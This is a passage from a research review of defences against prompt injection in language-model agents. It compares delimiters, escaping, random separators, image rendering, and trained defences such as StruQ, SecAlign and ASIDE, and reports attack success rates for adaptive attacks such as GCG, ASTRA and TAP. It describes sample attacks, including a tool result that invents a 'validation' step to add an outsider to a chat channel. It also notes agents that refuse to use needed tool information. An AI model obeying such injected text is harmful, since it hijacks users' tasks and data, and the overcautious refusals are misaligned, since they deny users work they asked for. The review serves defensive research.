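Escaping lowered the average success rate from 68% to 54%, but this drop overstates the protection because an attacker could choose the colon markers, which worked every time. The bare instruction, which forged no boundary, also nearly always worked, so fixing the structure would have left most of the problem in place. The choice of model mattered far more than the template. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded more than 90% of the time with or without escaping, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all of them in both conditions.

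These trials sent the whole prompt as a single user message, and the forged tags reached the model as ordinary text. Escaping the right characters matters more if a server converts such text into real role tokens, because unescaped tags are then more dangerous.

Escaping the right characters still doesn't control how the model reads them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put text inside one record, such as an email, that looked like the start of another record with a different sender. The records were in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields. The software added a backslash before each quotation mark in the attacker's text, so an ordinary parser would treat all of it as the body of the first email, but the language models often did not. Across six models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude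 Opus 4.5, 31 to 43% of attacks made the model report the attacker's false value as genuine.

Attacks on GPT-5.2 worked even when the forged punctuation was incorrect, succeeding 42% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 39% with dollar signs in their place. Choi and colleagues then removed quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the untrusted fields. This cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%. Web addresses and file paths need those characters.

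Filtering can therefore guarantee only that the exact closing delimiter never appears inside the data, and even that requires a correctly written filter, since deleting "END" once from "ENENDD" leaves "END". Reserved role tokens give a similar guarantee for role tags. In a database, such a guarantee is enough because the parser accepts only exact syntax, but a language model may accept a near match or obey a sentence that contains no delimiters. *LTBD* (2026) instead trains the model to recognise boundaries in the prompt. In its tests, forging the delimiters raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.00% to 0.48%.

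### Persuasion inside an intact boundary

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test defences that included Spotlighting with delimiters and task repetition, which they call prompt sandwiching. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95% against each of these two defences. Participants in the human competition produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against task repetition.

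The rates differ widely from model to model. The table gives the share of scenarios that the static attack broke, then the share that the adaptive search broke.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Task repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

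The 1% figure comes from Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, and that training accounts for most of the result. On Gemini and Llama, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the static attack. It helped GPT-5 Mini against the adaptive search, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break that model too. Spotlighting also cut the share of ordinary tasks Llama completed from 57% to 39%, but changed the other models' completion rates by about 5 points or less.

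Many successful attacks did not tamper with the delimiters. In one, the user wanted the agent to do something in a workplace chat, and the attacker used a tool result to claim that company policy required a one-time validation first. The "validation" was to invite an outsider and add them to a channel. This presented the attacker's goal as a prerequisite for the user's, so an agent could treat complying as a way to help the user.

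Repeating the user's task cannot easily fix this. Repetition is meant to keep the model on the task, but here the model is already pursuing the task and relying on a false account of how to complete it. Emphasising the task might even make the model more likely to take the supposed first step. Delimiters do show that the account came from outside, but the agent often needs guidance from outside text to complete a task, as with the page of printer instructions. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without these defences.

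*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's tests on Gemini 2.0 of a form of Spotlighting closer to word marking. The software inserted control tokens throughout the retrieved text and told the model not to trust instructions between them. In the tests, a calendar entry contained text meant to make the model reveal a passport number from earlier in the conversation. Spotlighting helped only marginally, even against attacks that researchers had optimised on the undefended model. A plain warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information worked much better. A similar explanation before the text did not, so position probably explains much of the difference. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

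Neither study tested Spotlighting with encoding. Its near-perfect results come from the static keyword attack, so they don't show how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

### Random and changing delimiters

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling chooses a random pair of separators for each request. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, give a formula for the chance that an attack succeeds when the attacker knows the list of separators but not which pair is in use:

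P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

Here n is the number of pairs, and p is the average chance that an attack works when the attacker guesses wrong. The first term covers structural failure, assuming a correct guess always succeeds. The second covers attacks that work without the right separator, including ordinary persuasion. With 84 pairs and p = 5%, the total is 1.2% + 4.9% = 6.1%. Adding more pairs reduces the first term towards zero, but the total stays above 5%.

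The formula also covers only one attempt. An attacker who guesses one of 84 pairs in each of 100 requests has about a 70% chance of guessing correctly at least once.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to generate and refine separators, keeping those that resisted attacks best. Long separators with labels such as "BEGIN" worked better than short symbols or emoji. They then ran 1,200 attacks five times each on an agent that summarised text. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time.

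The test was not adaptive, and Wang and colleagues had refined the separators using variants of the strongest attacks in their collection. With the same separators on GPT-3.5, attack success ranged from 21% to 95% across five wordings of the explanation in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts, but they studied only summarisation.

A separator from a fixed list may also help an attacker later if it appears in a reply. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generate a new pair of separators for every request. On Llama-3.3-70B, this cut the success rate of an attack that used disguised spelling and an urgent tone from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fall from 45% to 38% was not statistically significant.

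Unpredictability probably does not explain the improvement on Llama. The attack was a fixed text, and no separator leaked in any of its runs, so even the old separators were effectively secret. The new separators were also long and clearly labelled, which may have made the boundary more noticeable. A comparison with equally long, labelled separators that never change would help test this.

Changing separators limits the damage from a leak but cannot prevent one. The model repeated the boundary markers every time an attack included a request to do so. Dorzhiev and Liu found no loss of quality on 100 ordinary requests, but a language model judged the answers and gave nearly all of them full marks, so the test could not have detected much difference. All 16 of their test texts were fixed in advance.

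Random codes can also protect the structure inside a document. Choi and colleagues added a six-character code to each genuine field name in their JSON records and told the model to trust only fields with that code. This cut the attack success rate to 3% or less on all six models. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 7 points on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and hardly changed on the others. They also used random codes to identify buttons and links on web pages. No attack worked without the right code, but attackers who had it succeeded 60 to 100% of the time. The method cannot protect plain prose, because the codes must be attached to named fields or elements.

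### Rendering text as an image

Models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, while images in their training are usually there to be described or asked about. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) use this difference as a defence in *Render Before Reading*. Their software turns every tool output into an image and leaves the system prompt and the user's request as text. An attacker who controls only text cannot turn the image back into text, so the boundary between the two is secure against such an attacker.

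In the first experiment, six models received two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image. The models could follow either type alone, but when the two conflicted, they followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image. This tests the same kind of preference as the experiments on role tags, with the image format marking lower authority.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence in September 2026 with two adaptive automated attacks. Both also optimised text for delivery as images. Seven experts spent a further 144 hours attacking the defence by hand. The researchers then replayed every attack they had found against all six models. The table shows the share of AgentDojo banking scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

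| Model | Tool output as text | Tool output as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

This is much stronger evidence than the tests of random separators. It shows a large benefit for three models but almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The two most robust models also gained little, perhaps because the attacks that still worked on them relied less on the text format. A static test would have missed some remaining weaknesses. On the full set of AgentDojo domains, fixed attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 with images.

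How much task accuracy drops depends on whether the agent needs to copy text exactly. On a customer-service benchmark, rendering every tool output as an image lowered success by only 1 to 2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software and one misread character can make a code edit fail, it lowered success from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. Images also use more tokens than the text they replace, but the total cost of running the agent at most doubled in these tests.

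The method offers no protection when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned document. Its effectiveness also depends on how developers train their models. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks delivered as images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training agents to operate software from screenshots could weaken the defence in the same way.

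## Reserved tokens that models are trained to obey

Changing the prompt doesn't retrain the model, so the model must infer a marker's meaning from a short explanation. A developer who can retrain the model can teach it that meaning directly. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign do this. Each marks the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens, uses software to keep those tokens out of the data, and trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction the model should ignore. The three came from overlapping teams, first at UC Berkeley and later also at Meta.

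### StruQ

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, replaced the usual single prompt with two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data. A request passes through three stages:

1. A filter deletes any text in the data that spells out a reserved token, and repeats until there is nothing left to delete.
2. The software joins the two inputs into one sequence, with reserved tokens marking where the instruction, the data and the response begin.
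3. A model fine-tuned on sequences in this format generates the response.

Each reserved token starts with the vector of an ordinary word or symbol, such as "instruction", and fine-tuning then changes that vector. Without this initialization, the model did not learn the new tokens well enough during fine-tuning, and its responses were worse.

The training examples came from a public dataset in which each example has an instruction, sometimes some data, and a good response. Chen and colleagues left half of them unchanged. In a quarter, they added the instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also added a fake response and made-up delimiters to make the original task look finished. Examples without data stayed as they were. The target response always answered the original instruction. For example, if the instruction is to summarise a note, and the note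 ends with a request for the capital of France, the target is a summary that doesn't mention Paris.

They tested the method on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 inputs whose data contained a request to print a particular word. The best hand-written attack succeeded on 96% of inputs without the defence, and none succeeded on more than 2% with it. The quality of ordinary responses hardly changed. Automated attacks did much better against the defence. TAP, a black-box search, succeeded on 9% of inputs for Llama and 36% for Mistral, and GCG, a white-box gradient attack, on 58% and 56%.

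The reserved tokens may have contributed less to these results than the filter and the training. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary text as delimiters but kept the filter and the training, attacks using forged delimiters still succeeded on at most 1% of inputs. The main measured benefit of the reserved tokens was slightly better responses.

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the boundary more directly, by replacing the genuine delimiters in some training examples with fakes and training the model to answer those examples with an error message. Without the filter, the most successful of six attacks worked on 70% of inputs, compared with 41% for a model with no defensive training. The model also rejected some legitimate requests.

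### SecAlign and the preference loss

StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the loss

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where x is an input containing an injected instruction and y_w is the wanted response. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, point out that this loss does not include y_l, the response to the injected instruction. In a classifier with two possible answers, making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible responses of length L, so training can make the wanted response more likely while barely affecting the one the attacker wants.

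An obvious alternative is to reward the model for lowering p(y_l | x) as well. But there is no limit to how far training can lower it, and models trained on this simple difference tend to become incoherent. SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model to prefer one response over another:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

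- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- Each ratio shows how much training has raised or lowered the probability of that response.
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

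When training begins, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the wanted response by 5 and lowers that of the unwanted one by 45, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 50), or about 0.007. Separating the responses further would barely reduce the loss, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

The preference pairs need no human labelling because each injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, whose response serves as the unwanted response, y_l. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted response to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the wanted response less likely.

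Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct against three hand-written attacks and three optimised ones, including GCG. The hand-written attacks never worked. The most successful optimised attack worked on 1% of inputs for Mistral and 8% for Llama, compared with 27% and 45% for the same models trained with StruQ. The researchers suggested that it "may be possible" to make language models secure against prompt injection.

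### Meta SecAlign

SecAlign's original tests used short text-processing tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports in its 2026 revision that SecAlign severely damaged a larger model's ability to act as an agent. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards.

They traced much of the damage to the position of the injected instructions. SecAlign's training examples always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, that could be the user's genuine request, which follows the system message. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

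Meta SecAlign puts the injected instruction at the start of the data in 45% of training examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitates a finished conversation followed by a new request, so it goes at the end. The undefended model also generates the training responses, which previously came from an outdated model. When both versions used self-generated responses, varying the injection's position raised AgentDojo task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%, while the success rate of static attacks rose from zero to 1.9% of attacked scenarios.

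That completion rate is well above the undefended model's because the training happened to stop Llama-3.3-70B from repeating tool calls or failing to make them. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine why, and the other models they tested did not improve, so the result does not mean the defence generally improves agents.

Meta SecAlign reduced the success rate of static attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model from 53.8% to 0.5% on the InjecAgent benchmark and from 99.7% to 4.0% on the SEP benchmark. The adaptive attack GCG still succeeded on 47.1% of the inputs it was tested on, and on 20.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks defeat the method.

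### Tests with broader tasks and stronger attackers

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one injected request, to print the word "Hacked". In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should face many combinations of user tasks and injected tasks. They measure an attack by how well the model performs the injected task:

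attack success value = average of U(f(p_t ‖ z ‖ p_e), r_e)

Here p_t is the user's prompt with its data, p_e is the injected prompt, and z is the text the attacker puts between them. The function f gives the model's response, and U scores that response against r_e, the correct answer to the injected task. For a spam-detection task, U is accuracy.

Jia and colleagues found that StruQ and SecAlign were vulnerable to existing attacks under this method, and more vulnerable to adaptive ones. Both defences also substantially reduced the models' general abilities. The original studies missed this reduction because they compared each model's responses with those of an older model. If the older model is weak enough, a damaged model can beat it as often as an undamaged one.

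Attackers do not need access to a model's weights to defeat this kind of training. The black-box search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of AgentDojo scenarios against Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model. The model's developers had reported a 1.9% success rate for static attacks. The two figures come from different selections of scenarios, but that could hardly explain the gap.

White-box attackers have also improved on standard GCG. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) presents ASTRA, an attack that uses the model's internal attention values. The paper compares ASTRA with GCG on 40 test inputs, using the same number of steps and the same starting strings for both. The table shows the share of inputs on which each attack succeeded against SecAlign.

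| Tokens the attacker adds | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Even GCG did far better here than in SecAlign's own tests, which allowed 20 tokens. Five more tokens nearly tripled ASTRA's success rate on Llama. The first 20 tokens came after the injected instruction and the extra ones came before it, so part of the improvement may come from having tokens on both sides. A real attacker who controls a web page could add far more than 35 tokens.

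StruQ was weaker. Ordinary GCG with 20 tokens broke 28 of the 40 inputs on Mistral and 23 on Llama. ASTRA broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama, bringing the totals to 38 and 31. A second run of GCG from another starting string might also have broken some of the inputs that ASTRA added.

Yang and colleagues attack copies of the model saved during its defensive training, starting on each copy with strings that worked on the one before. Their attack succeeded on up to 100% of 50 inputs against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign. Standard GCG reached 6% against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, and giving it as many steps as the new attack barely helped, so the new attack's advantage came mostly from its better starting strings.

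The attack also succeeded on 80% of 20 examples that each contained a different injected instruction, compared with 15% for standard GCG with the same number of steps. With copies approximated by blending the original and defended weights, it succeeded on 90% of 20 inputs.

Some of the resulting strings worked on models the attacker could only query. Yang and colleagues used ten inputs to develop one string against a Llama-3 model trained with SecAlign. The string succeeded in 63.9% of attacks on Meta SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model, which Meta built from Llama 3.1. Strings developed on Mistral or Qwen never worked on that model, so this risk applies mainly to closely related models.

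### Why an attention objective works better

GCG uses gradients to pick which token changes to test for making the attacker's chosen reply more probable. Pandya and colleagues checked whether the gradients helped against a defended model by replacing the suggested changes with random ones. The random version did about as well over repeated runs from different starting strings, so GCG was working largely by trial and error.

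ASTRA begins by optimising an earlier stage of the model's calculation. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which divides its attention among the tokens so far. For one head, the loss is

1 − Σ_{j∈J} A[n][j]

where n is the last token, A[n][j] is the share of its attention that goes to token j, and J is the set of positions occupied by the attacker's instruction. The loss reaches zero when all of that attention goes to the instruction. If the injected instruction were the only text in the input, the model would normally follow it, provided the request was harmless. ASTRA tries to bring the model close to that situation without removing the user's request.

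To weight the attention heads in ASTRA, Pandya and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each head's attention would affect the probability of the wanted reply. They gave the more sensitive heads more weight and ignored the least sensitive three quarters. In the tests with 30 added tokens, ASTRA minimised the attention loss for 350 steps, then switched to the ordinary GCG objective for the last 150. GCG made much better progress when it started from strings found with the attention loss.

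This probably works because attention lets the attacker measure partial success. A token that draws slightly more attention to the injected instruction may not noticeably change the model's reply, so a search that scores only the reply could discard it. With the attention loss, the search keeps that token, and many such changes together can make it possible for the ordinary search to find the wanted reply.

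The reserved tokens stay intact, and the attacker never has to imitate them. The added text draws attention away from the user's instruction. Yang and colleagues found the same shift as their attack strings improved. The shift also fits Gupta and Tembey's finding that attention moving away from the user's task was a good sign of a successful injection, though their prompts came from a different set of attacks.

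### What the training may have taught

The empty replies from SecAlign-trained agents show how a model can score well in training without learning the intended boundary between instructions and data. In the training examples, both the reserved tokens and the position of the last instruction identified the data, so a rule based on either cue would have produced the right responses.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts in controlled experiments on how models tell system text from user text. Fine-tuned models often relied on the type of task or on how close an instruction was to the start of the input. Adding training examples that contradicted a shortcut helped only partly, and tended to mean patching one weakness after another. The study's remedy is to change the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence.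 It leaves a gap in the numbering between system and user tokens, which marks the boundary for the model whatever the text contains.

A comparison in the StruQ study may show the task-type shortcut. An earlier defence, BIPIA, also used special delimiters, but it trained on hand-written attacks that differed in kind from users' genuine instructions. Against the BIPIA-trained model, a simple attack that said to ignore earlier instructions succeeded on 5% of BIPIA's own test inputs and 54% of StruQ's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to reject a type of instruction wherever it appeared. StruQ takes injected and genuine instructions from the same dataset to prevent this. The two defences differ in other ways, including BIPIA's lack of clean training examples, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

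Models may also learn to recognise the wording of known attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes an attacker who got past a training-based defence by rewriting a command as a first-person account of work already under way. A further experiment on Qwen3-4B provides stronger evidence. Researchers expanded the training data with attacks from a model that had learned to attack through reinforcement learning. The retrained model was better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacking model had mostly produced variations on two templates, so the extra examples added little variety.

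Still, these defences teach models more than where injections appear or which phrases they use. Meta SecAlign's training never put an injection in the middle of the data. When Chen and colleagues inserted 2 to 10 injections with the same goal into each of 11,000 news articles, the attack success rate was 52.9% on the original 70-billion-parameter model and zero after training. They also asked the models to rewrite commands without carrying them out. The trained model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original, so it had not learned to discard everything phrased as a command. These tests were fixed, though, and an attacker could search for wording that the training did not cover.

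### Learnable trust-boundary delimiters

*LTBD*, published in October 2026, adds four delimiter tokens to mark the start and end of the instructions and the data, and trains only their vectors. One part of the loss rewards the model's normal response to the clean input. The other is a preference term, like SecAlign's but without the frozen reference model, that favors this response over the one the undefended model produced under attack. The undefended model sometimes resists an attack, and the published procedure does not exclude those cases, so training may discourage some good responses.

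The position of the new tokens strongly affected how well they worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the preference term, hand-written attacks succeeded on 23.08% of inputs when all four tokens were at the start of the prompt and 0.48% when they were at the boundaries. This is good evidence that the tokens do more than make the model generally cautious. With the full loss, those attacks failed on every input across four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ordinary responses were about as good as before.

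The adaptive tests were much narrower than those that broke the earlier defences. They tried five ways of forging the delimiters, all of which had appeared in the training data. The researchers reported no tests with GCG, ASTRA or a search that revised its text after each failure. Fully trained StruQ models also had a 0% attack success rate on the same hand-written attacks, so a 0% rate on them doesn't show whether the new delimiters avoid StruQ's known weaknesses.

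### Reasoning about the user's task

RETA, a reasoning-based defence from June 2026, trains a model to check its next action against the user's request. After each tool result, the model writes a short piece of reasoning that should identify any attempt in the result to redirect the agent and confirm that the planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone.

RETA first uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the undefended agent. To avoid variations on the same trick, it keeps a record of the strategies found so far and rewards attacks that this record does not explain well. It then trains the agent on the successful attacks, with separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task and producing reasoning that meets the two conditions.

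The table compares RETA with Meta SecAlign's training method on two smaller models. The attack columns show average results across six adaptive black-box attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases.

| Model and defence | Cases broken | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
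| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

RETA clearly reduced attack success on Qwen, although the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks than it did with Meta SecAlign. On Llama, the difference between the two defences is small for such a short test. These attacks also seem much weaker than the search that broke 96% of scenarios against the larger Meta SecAlign model. They succeeded in only 14.2% of cases on Llama without any defence, so RETA's low attack success rates are weak evidence of how well it would resist a better attacker.

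The reasoning appears to help. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, adding it to supervised training cut the success rate of a genetic search attack from 40.0% to 27.5%. In some of the remaining failures, the model described the attacker's request as untrusted and then carried it out. Other researchers have found a similar gap between recognising an attack and acting on that recognition.

In other failures, the agent was too cautious and refused to use information from a tool result that the user's task depended on. The second condition could lead to this. When a user asks an agent to set up a printer by following a web page, the request alone does not determine the right actions, because the steps are on the page.

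### Forged delimiters and persuasive text

A model can resist forged delimiters and still follow persuasive text inside real delimiters. The table uses StruQ's original results to compare attacks on the same models, showing the share of inputs on which each attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested the competition texts with the competition's own instructions and used one shared set of inputs for the other attacks.

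| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Near-copies, best version | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text from a human attack competition | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Fluent text refined by TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Strings optimised by GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Near-copies of the delimiters and TAP's fluent text worked almost equally well on the undefended models. StruQ stopped nearly all the near-copy attacks, but TAP still succeeded on more than a third of inputs for Mistral. Chen and colleagues found that 68% of the injected texts TAP had generated against the StruQ models were closely related to the user's task. In one case, the user wanted directions to Hollywood, and the injected text asked for the attacker's word as a sign of arrival. StruQ's training data contained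 only injections unrelated to the user's task, which may explain why related ones worked.

TAP also had about 100 attempts to improve each text, while the near-copies were fixed. The competition entries were fluent too, but they were not written for these models, and none worked. Refining the text against the defended model may therefore have mattered at least as much as its fluency. A fairer test would give an attacker the same number of attempts to refine forged delimiters alone, persuasive text alone, and both together.

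## Source information added to embeddings and attention

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign mark only the edges of untrusted text, so the model has to keep track of the boundary across everything in between. A developer who can change the model's architecture can instead mark every token, by changing how the model represents untrusted text or how strongly it attends to it.

### A signal the attacker cannot write

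The application labels each token's source separately from the text, so an attacker who edits a web page can change its words but not their labels. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email client that labels what its user types as instructions and every email as data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, describe the model's problem as guessing a vector's source. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

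P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce vectors with the same distribution and 1 if their vectors never overlap. An ordinary model gives the word "print" the same starting vector whoever wrote it. For that word TV is 0, and a guess based on the vector alone is wrong half the time. If the starting vector also depends on the source, TV can be 1 and the error can fall to zero.

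However, a model that can identify the source may still obey the wrong one. An attention step adds up contributions from all the tokens it reads:

new vector = Σ (trusted tokens) a_j v_j + Σ (untrusted tokens) a_j v_j

where a_j is the attention paid to token j and v_j is the information taken from it. A model needs the second sum to summarise a web page, but that sum can carry the page's commands as well as its facts. Only training teaches the later layers to treat the two differently, and they may learn to ignore the source or even to undo the change that marked it.

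Pant and colleagues prove that when all text passes through shared representations, correct behaviour on a finite set of training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on every rewording. Their proof doesn't show how often a given model will fail. They exempt designs with a source tag that survives every layer and that attention cannot modify, and they name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE applies its mark only once, before the first layer, so experiments have to show how well the mark survives.

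### Adding a vector and rotating one

Suppose a model represents each token with two numbers, and "print" is (3, 1) in an instruction. Adding a fixed vector, such as (0, 2), could mark the same word as data. So could rotating the word's vector by 90 degrees, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁).

| | As an instruction | As data, by adding | As data, by rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "print" | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (−1, 3) |
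| Cosine similarity to the instruction version | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| A word with a vector ten times as long | (30, 10) | (30, 12) | (−10, 30) |
| Cosine similarity to the instruction version | 1 | 0.998 | 0 |

Adding a vector moves every word's embedding by the same distance, which makes little difference to a long embedding. Rotation moves every embedding by the same angle and keeps its length. It also preserves the angles between data words, so the model can still use them to identify words with related meanings. A later layer could learn to undo either change by subtracting the added vector or rotating the embeddings back.

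### Instructional Segment Embedding

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for each role. The starting vector for token m is

x_m = E_tok[t_m] + E_seg[h_m]

where t_m is the token, h_m is its role (system, user, data or output), and each E is a table of learned vectors. The method, known as ISE, adds only four vectors to the model, which learns them during ordinary fine-tuning.

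The researchers compared Llama-2-13B using special delimiters alone with the same model using both delimiters and ISE. The table shows the average success rate of four fixed attacks designed to make the model output the word "hacked".

| Fine-tuning data | Position of the attack | Delimiters | Delimiters and ISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | End of the data | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| No attacks | Start and end | 49.3% | 38.9% |
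| Includes attacks | End of the data | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Includes attacks | Start and end | 17.1% | 9.7% |

The quality of ordinary replies changed by at most 1.5 points. But ISE alone worked only when the training included attacks. Across a larger set of 17 attacks, models trained without attacks failed about 75% of the time with delimiters alone, ISE alone or neither, and 49% of the time with both. The role vectors seem to have helped the model use a boundary that was also marked in the text.

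A later comparison found much less benefit. Zverev and colleagues tested ISE on the same model, also with special tokens at the boundaries, and placed the same four attacks at the end of the data. Attack success fell by only about one point. They used a different version of the training data, so the benefit may depend on details of the fine-tuning.

### ASIDE

ASIDE leaves instruction tokens alone and rotates the starting vector of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and applies the two-dimensional rotation to each pair:

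(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

This adds no learned parameters. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best. They then fine-tuned six models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary instruction data with no attacks. The table shows average attack success across those models. The plain models had special boundary tokens and a prompt explaining which text was data.

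| Fixed attacks | Plain model | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in documents (BIPIA) | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Hidden in code (BIPIA) | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| At the end of the data (StruQ's attacks) | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| At the start and end (StruQ's attacks) | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The effect varied widely between models. The success rate of attacks placed at the end of the data fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3-8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. General reply quality stayed close to that of the plain models. However, Mistral-7B carried out only 25.3% of the test instructions placed in the instruction section, down from 45.0%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to an unreliable measure.

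To test whether the rotation itself caused the improvement, the researchers ran a trained ASIDE model on 1,000 examples with an instruction injected into the data. They then replaced the injected words' rotated vectors with the unrotated ones used for instructions, changed nothing else, and ran the model again. It followed the injected instruction almost twice as often in the second run. The text was identical in both runs, so the wording cannot explain the difference. However, the change also made the injected words stand out from the rotated text around them, and that contrast could account for some of the increase.

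ASIDE's mark also lasts beyond the first layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the input with both ISE and ASIDE. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the plain model's level with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. The cosine similarity between the final token's hidden state and the plain model's rose above 0.9 by layer 9 with ISE, while with ASIDE it peaked at 0.8 and then fell to about 0.7. The model had therefore not simply learned to reverse ASIDE's rotation.

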